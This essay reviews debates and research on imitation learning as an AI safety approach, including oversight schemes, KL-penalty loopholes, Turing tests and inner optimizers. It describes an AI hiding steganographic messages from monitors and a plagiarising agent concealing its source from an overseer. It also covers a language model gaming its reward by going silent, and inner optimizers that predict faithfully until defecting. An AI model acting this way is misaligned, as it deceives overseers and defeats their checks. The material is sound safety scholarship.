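A milder version of the infinite penalty occurs in practice. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied agents that seek reward but are penalised for departing from a learned copy of a demonstrator. If the copy's actions vary around an average with variance σ², then an agent whose average action differs by *d*, with the same variance, incurs a penalty of *d*²/(2σ²). For a difference of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01, and 5 nats when it is 0.001. The researchers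 used a copy whose average behaviour earned 60 per cent of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance of its actions. Lower variance slowed the agent's learning or stopped it entirely. At even smaller variances, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent.

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano's post that he didn't see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would fall short. He said too little data or a poor approximation might cause failures like the robot's, but otherwise an imitator would learn as much of the human's behavior as it could. Cohen thought that wanting the robot simply to stack the blocks amounted to wishing for a safe version of more capable AI. He agreed that such an AI would be better if somebody could show it was safe.

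That last point is fair, since people would choose imitation for its safety and might accept some loss of usefulness. His first point helps only if the learner lacks data, and more recordings of fast stacking will not speed up the robot's arm. Language models have the same problem, because they can type anything a person can type but can't always do the thinking behind it. Suppose an accountant writes down correct totals without showing any working, and a model can add a long column line by line but not in one go. The accountant's records contain no line-by-line addition, so copying them teaches the model to write a plausible wrong total. Training that rewards correct totals avoids this, because a slow correct answer gets the same reward as a fast one. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on this kind of maximisation, but he also wanted to see whether direct imitation could be repaired.

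### Meeting halfway

His fix was to have the human demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, adds a second AI system called Eva, which looks at finished work and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still succeeding at the task. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh and needs no description of the task. In the blocks example, Eva soon learns to tell them apart because only Hugh is fast. Hugh therefore slows down to ten seconds, which gives Arthur a successful demonstration it can match.

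The apprenticeship post on Arbital describes a subtler case, a video game in which Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the learner, cannot do. Eva, who tries to tell them apart, may adopt the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then spends its time trying to collect stars and finishes with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score by ignoring them. Christiano proposes that Hugh examine Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to look for another difference. If the rule is a simple weighted sum, Hugh can read the weights. In harder cases, he might control the game through an AI assistant, with commands such as "move to point X", so that his movements no longer look distinctively human.

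Arthur can learn only the tasks that it and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart, which Christiano called the "intersection" of their abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, a system trained this way can't move at all. The method can therefore produce a system much weaker than either of them, and Christiano relied on bootstrapping to make up the difference. The method also needs an Eva who can tell success from failure and whose rules Hugh can understand.

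Most of the time, the finished system would simply act. Occasionally it would first call in Hugh, who would choose his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which action was whose. She would gain a point if right and lose one if wrong, and Arthur's score would be the reverse of hers. Christiano found this reassuring because Arthur would be trying to win a guessing game, with no stake in what happened in the world. And if Eva could recognise a catastrophic action, she would attribute it to Arthur, because Hugh would hardly ever choose one.

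Cohen thought meeting halfway looked like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than plain imitation. That seems wrong in the blocks example, where meeting halfway teaches the robot to stack but plain imitation teaches it to fail. Christiano pointed out that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks their systems can manage using methods the systems can copy. The safety claim is weaker, however, because it covers only the differences Eva can see.

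### Hidden messages in cat drawings

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) included "difficulty imitating human behavior" among six potential problems with highly capable AI. In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compared two ways of training an imitator. The first is adversarial, like Christiano's game, in which one system produces answers and another tries to distinguish them from a human's. This method is good at exposing incompetence. For example, if humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles, the distinguisher can catch an imitator that cannot by checking its solutions. But if the task is to produce photographs of cat drawings, the imitator could hide coded messages in its photographs, and a distinguisher that can't detect the messages would be unable to penalise them.

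Taylor called the second method "retrodiction". The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the trainer scores it, again using log loss, on the probability it gave to the human's real answer. Hidden messages now worsen the imitator's score, because any probability it gives to doctored photographs is probability it can't give to real ones. If doctored photographs make up 1 per cent of what it would produce, it scores at least 0.01 nats worse on average than a perfect copy.

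Taylor listed "no steganography problem" as an advantage of this method. Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. Her claim is slightly too generous, because an imitator that hides a message in one photograph in a million loses only a millionth of a nat. She also saw two drawbacks. It may be easy to produce an answer like a human's but hard to calculate how probable that answer was, and the score doesn't show how good the imitator is in absolute terms. An average of −40 might be excellent or terrible, depending on how predictable humans are at the task.

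Later work has combined the two approaches. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), the learner plays the adversarial game with a KL penalty for straying from a reference, which may be an imitator already trained to predict the demonstrator's actions. The penalty encourages the learner to stay near that imitator, so it helps only to the extent that the imitator is a good copy of the demonstrator.

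### X and only X

The photographs are a small case of what Yudkowsky, in his 2018 critique of Christiano's scheme, called the X-and-only-X problem. His example was a program requested to solve a Rubik's Cube. A developer can run the program, check that it solves cubes, and count its moves. Training against that test will produce a program that solves cubes, but the program might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals, and the test wouldn't show it. The developer wants a program optimised to solve cubes and for nothing else, and there is no simple test for that.

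Yudkowsky thought the gap would favour careless developers, who could train against the easy test immediately, while careful developers would first have to solve new basic problems. He counted the gap among several difficulties that together might easily add two years to a safe project.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. He said that training which optimises an agent only for X may produce an agent that is itself trying to achieve Y, and its actions would then serve both X and Y.

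Exact imitation avoids the whole problem. If Hugh wouldn't hide a transmitter in a cube-solving program, neither would an exact copy of him, so nobody has to write a test for transmitters. Yudkowsky thought this was a new way to avoid the usual dangers, and it was a large part of why he stayed interested in Christiano's work. He asked how quickly the protection disappears as the copy becomes less exact.

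Yudkowsky thought the loss depended on the kind of error. The copy's output might be numerically close to Hugh's, for instance a program of 10,000 characters in which 20 are different. If a clever adversary chose those 20, they might be enough for the transmitter, and he expected the guarantee to vanish "pretty damn fast". If people knew for certain that the copy differed from Christiano only in having five fewer IQ points, he thought the guarantee would be pretty good, since a slightly duller Christiano has no more wish to hide transmitters. He said that a copy that passes a Turing test, meaning that a human can't tell it from a person, comes with no guarantee about harms a human can't detect.

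Log loss partly answers his question. By the same arithmetic as for the photographs, an imitator that averages within 0.001 nats of a perfect copy can do things Hugh never does at most about 0.1 per cent of the time, though that still allows up to about a thousand such answers in every million. The protection weakens in proportion to the error, so a small error does not remove it. But the calculation covers only situations like those in training, and it requires knowing what a perfect copy would score, which, as Taylor pointed out, nobody knows.

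Christiano's loop of amplification and distillation also makes copies of copies, so Yudkowsky wanted reason to believe that an imperfect copy of a group of already imperfect copies would still be good. If one in 10,000 of a copy's answers is bad, Hugh consults 1,000 copies, and their errors are independent, he has a 9.5 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Cohen was less worried about errors in what a copy valued. In a 2019 exchange with Wei Dai, he argued that a system would have to make an extreme mistake to imitate humans as entirely indifferent to human life, and that small or moderate mistakes did not seem world-ending. This is plausible for a copy that acts as it predicts a human would. An imitator with aims of its own might save its rare departures from human behavior for the moments that mattered, but that is a different problem from copying human values inaccurately.

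Mathematics now supports Yudkowsky's judgement about the Turing test. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) explains that a model can hide a message in a picture so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly detect it from the picture, even with help from a superintelligent AI. But the models' probabilities reveal it, as Taylor's comparison would suggest, because the model that hid the message assigns that exact picture a very high probability and ordinary models don't.

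Kalai and colleagues use this to filter out bad answers. Their method takes a picture generated by one of several models and computes how likely each model was to produce it. With three models, two of them trustworthy, it accepts the picture with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all three. If no picture passes after a set number of tries, it returns nothing. In a test with 30 prompts, the untrustworthy model hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. The filter never returned any of these pictures. It returned nothing for 37 per cent of prompts when allowed one try, but always returned a picture when allowed four.

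This test was easy because the two trustworthy sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the untrustworthy source gave its own picture a probability of 1. Separately trained language models may agree so rarely on long answers that the filter would almost never let one through. With four tries, an untrustworthy model can also leak up to about 2.3 bits of information per answer, and the leaks add up over many answers.

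### Christiano's answer: look inside

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve X-and-only-X, but he didn't think it was achievable and had never meant to rely on it. He expected his copies to "mess up all over the place" and wanted to keep their stupidity from turning into hostility. For that he needed informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer checks an agent's actions and can also see into its reasoning, and a way to find the situations in which an agent would behave worst, or to show that there were none. If either proved impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

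Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a smarter overseer isn't enough. A weak agent A takes an action, and a stronger agent B rewards it. B wants A to do its best to maximise the action's true value. This works if B's reward estimates that value as well as A could. But A may know something about its own action that B doesn't. In Christiano's original example, B wants original art but can't distinguish it from plagiarism. If A copied an obscure picture, A knows its source, but B may never have seen the picture, however clever B is.

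One possible solution is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its picture, so that B has all the information A has. *Informed oversight* points out that B would then have to understand how A thinks. Christiano suggested building the explainer into the agent by having the two share some weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, so that the explainer could draw on the agent's internal knowledge.

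He also considered rewarding A with the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders identified a problem with this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. Suppose a plagiarised picture earns a rating of 8 if B doesn't know its origin and 1 if B does, and a good explanation earns a bonus of 2. A would then get a total of 3 for disclosing the plagiarism and 8 for staying silent. The bonus would have to exceed 7 for A to score higher by disclosing it, and with a bonus that large, A might choose its pictures for how well it could explain them.

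Christiano thought both tasks were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. His reply was a reasonable answer to the charge that his scheme depended on perfect copies. However, the safety guarantee no longer rested on imitation, which Yudkowsky agreed would work if it were exact, but on methods that did not yet exist.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers also use inexact copies to restrain systems that seek reward. When they train a base model further with reinforcement learning, they subtract from its reward a penalty that grows with KL(agent, base model). The penalty is meant to keep the agent close enough to an imitation of people that it can't do anything too inhuman. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this may fail.

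One problem is that developers can't estimate an agent's distance from a person the way they estimate its distance from the base model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how they make the base-model estimate by adding up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the text the agent wrote, then subtracting one total from the other. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that KL(learner, expert) requires the expert's own probabilities, which demonstrations don't supply, though demonstrations are enough to train on KL(expert, learner).

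Training keeps KL(human, copy) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent, copy) small. But safety depends on KL(agent, human), which can be infinite even when both of the others are tiny. Suppose Hugh would never wire the company's money to a stranger, but his copy gives this a probability of one in a million. The copy is still almost perfect by log loss. An agent that made the transfer every time would diverge from the copy by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which would be allowed if the limit were 20 nats. A system that acted as the copy predicted would make the transfer once in a million times, whereas a system seeking reward has an incentive to find such mistakes and exploit them.

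Cohen and colleagues found that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Even with a perfect copy, the agent would make only reward-maximising actions more likely. A limit of 1 per cent would let it do something Hugh never does 1 per cent of the time. A KL limit forbids that when the copy is perfect, because the penalty for doing anything with zero probability is infinite. The same infinite penalty kept the block-stacking robot from ever succeeding, and it applies equally to slow stacking and theft if Hugh does neither.

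Their main theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every computer program that might describe Hugh and gives shorter programs more weight. One program describes Hugh correctly. Another describes him as behaving normally until an action is about to send an email to the White House, and from then on doing whatever maximises a certain reward. If nobody has sent such an email, both programs fit the past data equally well, however much of it there is, and the second has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions took just 30 bits, its weight would be about a billionth of the correct program's. Once the unprecedented event happens, an agent could switch to near-maximal reward-seeking, and its total divergence from the learner's predictions would be only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continued.

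A realistic set of instructions would be longer, but the length doesn't depend on how many examples of Hugh the copy has seen. More data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues proved that these events run out more slowly than any computable function can describe. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data. The theorem assumes that nearly maximising the reward would be bad, for example because an agent could do it by seizing control of the reward. It also concerns a form of learning that no computer can carry out exactly.

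They therefore tried a real model, Mixtral. One copy, trained further with reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and a copy without that training played the student. The teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It could depart from the base model by at most 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others. With 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher also changed its line spacing to fit more silent turns into the conversation. Most of its departure from the base model came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost nothing to the total. With 10 nats, it also switched to silence, but less completely.

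A budget of 10 nats allows a teacher to always do something the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they were right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat version 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat version 85 per cent of the time.

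This is evidence for part of the argument, because the agent found and exploited a simple, inhuman habit that the base model had failed to rule out. But silence is a simple habit anyway, so the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximising plans in general are simple enough to exploit. There were also only a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. The result does fit the view in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post, that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences sounding natural, so a model could still write elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

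### When in doubt, ask

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the copy with a pessimistic one. The ordinary learner averages the predictions of its theories about Hugh. The pessimistic learner gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory that is still reasonably plausible. If three such theories put the chance of the bank transfer at 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the pessimistic copy puts it at zero. Its probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the machine asks a human for help.

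The pessimistic copy never gives an action more probability than Hugh does, provided the true description of Hugh is among the theories still under consideration, which a suitable setting makes very likely. An agent within 20 nats of this copy is therefore within 20 nats of Hugh. The method gives a guarantee from an inexact copy, but at the time nobody knew how to build even a practical approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits how superhuman the agent can be. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that people can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps are things they would never do themselves.

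*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead applied pessimism to the program that scores the agent's answers. With an ordinary scorer, agents trained without a KL penalty learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. With the pessimistic scorer, agents did better without the penalty than with it, even though they moved a long way from the base model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a cautious policy designed for the worst plausible conditions and combines it with safe learning from experience. Both methods already run on real systems, but neither keeps the guarantee about staying close to Hugh.

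*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the actual human instead of a copy. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a reward of −*L*. If *L* is 1,000, even a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving that reward from then on brings the agent's expected reward below −1, at which point a trusted human mentor takes control. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that the reward of −*L* will follow, so the open-mindedness that created a loophole in the imitation now leads the agent to hand over to the mentor.

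Mentors also take over at random, with a probability that falls from 10 per cent at the thousandth step to 1 per cent at the millionth. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to bring about any given simple kind of event. This agent isn't computable either, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. It also doesn't distinguish harmful novelty from useful novelty. If *L* were large enough to cover slow stacking, Hugh, as a mentor, would again have to stack the blocks slowly before a robot built this way would do so.

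## Does copying a human accurately take more ability than a human has?

If a copy of a person is safe only when it is very accurate, somebody has to build a very accurate one. In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky argued that this would take a machine far more capable than the person, and that anyone able to build such a machine would already have a dangerous AI.

### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

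Yudkowsky's first example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He thought it would be harder for a program to convince a scholar of Shusaku's games that it was Shusaku than to beat him, because it would have to play the moves he would have chosen, including the weak ones, whereas any winning move would do to beat him. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people are much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't pass for one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs the calculator's abilities as well as its own.

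By the same reasoning, a machine that passed a strong version of the Turing test would need every human ability that a judge could test in the time allowed. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to be much smarter than the people in the test, and probably smarter than anyone on Earth. A machine that copied people perfectly would have to be able to learn the equivalent of an entire human brain, and he didn't see how such a machine could be less than a superintelligence.

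He drew two consequences for Christiano's plan. First, it would be dangerously delayed, because somebody could build AI powerful enough to do enormous harm well before anyone could build AI accurate enough to copy people safely. Second, starting the plan would already require a superintelligence to do the copying, and nobody would have aligned that superintelligence, since the copying was supposed to be the way to get an aligned one.

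Yudkowsky didn't think a lower standard would help much. A plan might need only copies of people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day, as long as the copies stay sensible and well-meaning when thousands of them work together. He thought an AI that could produce such copies would still be smart enough to "slip all kinds of shenanigans past you".

Christiano replied "Totally agree" to the passage about the Turing test. He thought his plan could still work because it relied on checks such as informed oversight, rather than exact copying, to keep a clumsy copy from becoming hostile. Amplification would then have to make up for the clumsiness. If the oversight works, the plan can start with an early, clumsy copy, and neither the delay nor the missing starting point defeats it. Both remain serious problems for any plan whose safety depends on the copy being exact.

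In 2019 Wei Dai used the delay argument against Michael Cohen's defense of plain imitation, saying that a dangerous goal-directed agent could be built before an accurate imitator. Dai said a goal-directed agent needs to model people only as accurately as its task requires, while an imitator has to model them in full detail whatever the task. Playing chess, for example, requires no model of a person, and Dai thought even killing everyone probably didn't require a very accurate one.

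Cohen accepted this for chess and, to a lesser degree, for driving. But he thought an AI trying to take over the world would have to predict how people would reason about its moves under many possible plans. An imitator only has to predict a few people in the situations they actually face.

Dai also worried that an imitator would waste effort copying people's random errors and stray memories instead of their values and strategic reasoning. He noted that goal-directed programs had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had. Cohen replied that those programs can model the other players with little extra work, by assuming that everyone plays roughly as they do. He expected a copy's remaining errors to be mostly in harmless quirks.

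### How exact, and for how long?

Copying something can be hard without requiring the copier to be smarter overall. A ten-year-old with pencil and paper can pass for a calculator if nobody times the answers. Without the paper, the child lacks one narrow skill, and gaining it would not make them better at other things, such as chess. An upload of Hugh's brain would copy him exactly and be only as smart as he is. A machine needs extra ability when it has only Hugh's past behaviour and must predict from it what he will do next.

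How much extra ability the imitator needs depends partly on how long the test is. Suppose a program imitates Shusaku so well that each move gives the scholar, on average, 0.001 nats of evidence that the player isn't Shusaku. Over 100 moves, roughly one player's share of a long game, that adds up to 0.1 nats. By a standard inequality, even the best possible judge who starts at even odds and sees one game would be right at most about 61 per cent of the time. After 100 games the total is 10 nats, and a good enough judge would nearly always be right.

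However, a judge's success in detecting an imitation is weak evidence about whether it is dangerous. The scholar might catch the program because it plays one opening slightly too often, a harmless difference. Given a long enough test, a judge would also detect the slightly duller Christiano whom Yudkowsky was fairly content to trust.

The difficulty also depends on whether the machine has to imitate a particular person. It can make up a childhood and a job if it only has to pass for a human. But if it has to pass for Hugh in a conversation with his sister, it needs to know what happened to him, and however intelligent it is, it can't work out facts it has no evidence about.

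### From "too hard" to "no ceiling"

Yudkowsky returned to imitation in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that words expose only the surface of human thought and that the rest can't be put in any dataset, so training a powerful system entirely on human words would be hard and probably impossible. The exception was a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he thought such a system would no longer really work as an imitation of human thought.

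Written records leave out much of people's thinking, as the accountant's bare totals did. But people also write down much of their reasoning, in textbooks and in answers to each other's questions, and models can copy that. Developers now add reinforcement learning, so today's strongest systems aren't a direct test of a claim about training on human words alone.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting text, as GPTs (the language models behind ChatGPT) are trained to do, is harder than being the person who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The author only had to multiply 89 by 97. The model is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which takes far more work than multiplication when the numbers are large. Likewise, perfectly predicting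 the results section of a scientific paper would require knowing how the experiment came out.

Human errors are another example. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who works out which errors her character would make and performs them, without necessarily being prone to those errors herself.

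In 2018 the difficulty of copying people was a reason to think imitation would come too late to be useful. By 2023 companies had trained predictors on vast amounts of text, and people were using them even though they were far from perfect. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in the training task would stop such systems at human level, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Unlike those who had raised the old ceiling objection, he was warning that imitation might produce too much ability.

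Christiano agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors and that they would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he thought one could infer little about a model that was nowhere near perfect from the difficulty of predicting text perfectly. A comment in the same discussion compares this to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has shown no sign that it can.

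Christiano cared more about where a model's useful thinking comes from. A user can ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, the model has benefited from copying human reasoning. A model that predicted almost perfectly would be smart enough to have almost no use for the human's steps. Christiano expected AI to be transformative "well before approaching that limit", so he thought the source of its ability was an empirical question.

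Another commenter objected that brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that doing this perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. On this view, the differences between people and GPTs come from the data they receive, how they are built and how much computation they can use. A predictor with limited computation would not use it on errors that are close to random, and reproducing the reasoning behind a systematic error might be the least computationally demanding way to predict it.

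### Better than people at guessing the next word

Language models were better than people at predicting text well before they were better at most other things. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next word, or piece of a word, before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same material, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

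The gap was much smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, so it may be partly because people aren't used to how models split up words. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated which of two words was more likely to come next, and they again did worse than fairly small models.

The model with 125 million parameters was superhuman at next-word prediction but could not have done most of the players' jobs, so a system can have a better average score than people at predicting text without being smarter overall. But 56 per cent is far from the perfect prediction Yudkowsky had in mind, so we can't infer from this result what a perfect predictor would be like.

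Better prediction has also made language models less like human readers in some respects. People read a word faster when they expect it, so researchers can use reading times to measure what people expected. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how, as language models improved, their predictions first matched reading times more closely, and then less closely from about 2022. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the same decline whether a model improves because of its larger size or more training data.

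Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch with human reading times to the models' memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words of English by the age of 12, while Llama 3, a Meta model, trained on as many as 15 trillion. It therefore predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a word many readers don't expect. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) likewise notes that larger models seem to predict rare words too accurately to match human reading times. Models also remember the text in front of them almost perfectly, so they can predict the words of a repeated passage with near certainty, which people cannot do.

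However, a language model learns to predict what the writer wrote, so a mismatch with readers is not necessarily a failure to copy. Asking people to finish incomplete sentences gives a closer comparison, and *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that models diverge meaningfully from people's preferences on this task too.

Oh and Linzen's remedy is to give models less training text and a worse memory. If they are right, copying a human reader well takes less of some abilities than current models have. The other way to get a good copy would be Yudkowsky's actress, a model that can give the answer and can also predict that Hugh doesn't know it.

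### Passing for somebody

In a three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, played by undergraduates and paid online participants. Some models had instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced the judge that it was the person in 73 per cent of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B did so in 56 per cent. Without it, they succeeded in 36 and 38 per cent respectively. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, succeeded in 23 per cent, which shows that the judges weren't just guessing.

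Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 convinced the judge that it was human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

A perfect copy of a human would convince the judge half the time. GPT-4.5 did so 73 per cent of the time, so it was noticeably different from the people it competed with. A judge who always reversed their verdict would have been right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that GPT-4.5 in one sense failed to be indistinguishable from a human, but they add that some real people would also seem more human than others.

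The judges mostly made small talk, and only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Verdicts were among the most accurate when the judge noticed that a witness didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. To pass, they had to hide some of their abilities, and a persona description was enough to get them to do it.

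How often a machine passes as human also depends on the judge. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 conversations from an earlier two-party test. The original judges, who each questioned a single witness, were right 64.8 per cent of the time. Students who only read the transcripts were right 48.6 per cent of the time. They judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78 per cent of the time, and the real people 58.2 per cent of the time. Rathi and colleagues recruited the two groups of judges differently, so the chance to ask questions may not explain the whole difference.

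In another study, judges could take as long as they liked. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested GPT-5.2 in Finnish, expecting Finnish judges to detect it more easily because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own instructions for playing a human. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

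Judges who relied on style were wrong more often than right, frequently because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did better when they asked about personal experience or tested for known weaknesses of language models. There were only 36 games, so the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong in the long run. Segersven and Henttonen also had the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue.

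These experiments refute the broadest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because LLaMa-3.1-405B passed for a person without being smarter than everyone on Earth. They don't settle the claim he meant, which was about a test that could bring out any ability a person can show in the time allowed. The games lasted five minutes and had a median of eight messages, mostly about everyday life. A day of questions from a suspicious expert would require much more ability.

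### Passing for someone in particular

Christiano's proposals call for a copy of a particular overseer, and models are much worse at imitating individuals. In an early result that seemed encouraging, Park and colleagues built agents from information about roughly 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews, and had each agent answer survey questions as its person would. The agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

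*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) argues that much of the accuracy in such studies comes from knowing how people answer on average. Suppose the average answer to a question about jazz is 60 out of 100, and Hugh answers 85. A model that answers 60 for everyone will often be fairly close, but it has learned nothing about Hugh. To measure what a model has learned about him, Ahn, Mao and Lee subtract the average from his answer and check how well the model predicts the remaining 25 points.

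In four public datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the variation in how individuals differed from the average. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

People are inconsistent, which limits how accurately anything can copy them, but this explains only part of the gap between the copy and the person. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 per cent of the variation in their differences from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation came from people's reactions to particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro, rather than from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of that question-by-question pattern, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

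More information about each person helped a little. In another dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent of the variation with no description of the person, 2.19 per cent with basic demographic facts and 4.44 per cent with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 with the full record. Ahn and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained further on people's answers. One produced answers that varied almost as widely as real people's, but both became worse at predicting who would give which answer.

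Yudkowsky's argument was about ability, but some of this failure may come from missing information. If nothing in Hugh's record mentions food, no model can infer from it that he dislikes cilantro. Ahn and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap was due to poor records and how much to models that failed to use them. A simple statistical method using the same records explained 9 per cent of the variation, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. But it was also trained on other people's answers to the same question, which GPT-4.1 was not given.

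Models therefore became useful long before they became accurate copies of particular people. The systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 did not need to pass for mathematicians. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would be transformative well before it could predict people perfectly. The evidence that those abilities came from copying human reasoning is weaker, because the systems also learned from reinforcement. In the experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, however, the base model wrote most of each solution.

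The same order of events supports Yudkowsky's delay argument. Very capable AI exists, but no one has built an exact copy of a trustworthy person. A developer who wanted to rely on such a copy for safety would still have to wait for it while others kept building stronger systems.

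## Would a system that predicts humans well have dangerous aims of its own?

Suppose a program has learned to predict Hugh's emails almost perfectly. It may simply work out what Hugh would write. Or it may contain a part that has a different goal, understands that good predictions keep it in use, and predicts Hugh accurately until a false prediction would serve that goal better. Either way, the program would write the same emails throughout training.

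Researchers call such a part an inner optimizer because it sits inside a system trained for another purpose and searches for ways to reach its own aim. It would be a worse problem than an inexact copy, because it would choose when to go wrong, whereas an inexact copy goes wrong wherever it happens to be inaccurate.

Michael Cohen, who defended plain imitation against Wei Dai in 2019, later wrote *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). The paper restates six arguments for expecting inner optimizers in imitators and rejects them all. Only two of the six existed during the debate of 2015–2018, one that Yudkowsky made in 2008 and one that Christiano published in 2016. David Krueger and a group led by Evan Hubinger each added one in 2019, Gwern Branwen added one in 2022, and Yudkowsky added another in 2023. But the general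 worry was already present in 2018, when Christiano listed "optimization daemons", an earlier name for inner optimizers, among the difficulties his approach still faced.

### Nobody has taken over the world

Cohen and Hutter begin by arguing that a machine that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they argue that it also pushes it towards being safe, and that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a careful argument. Their claim covers only extinction, since a good imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud.

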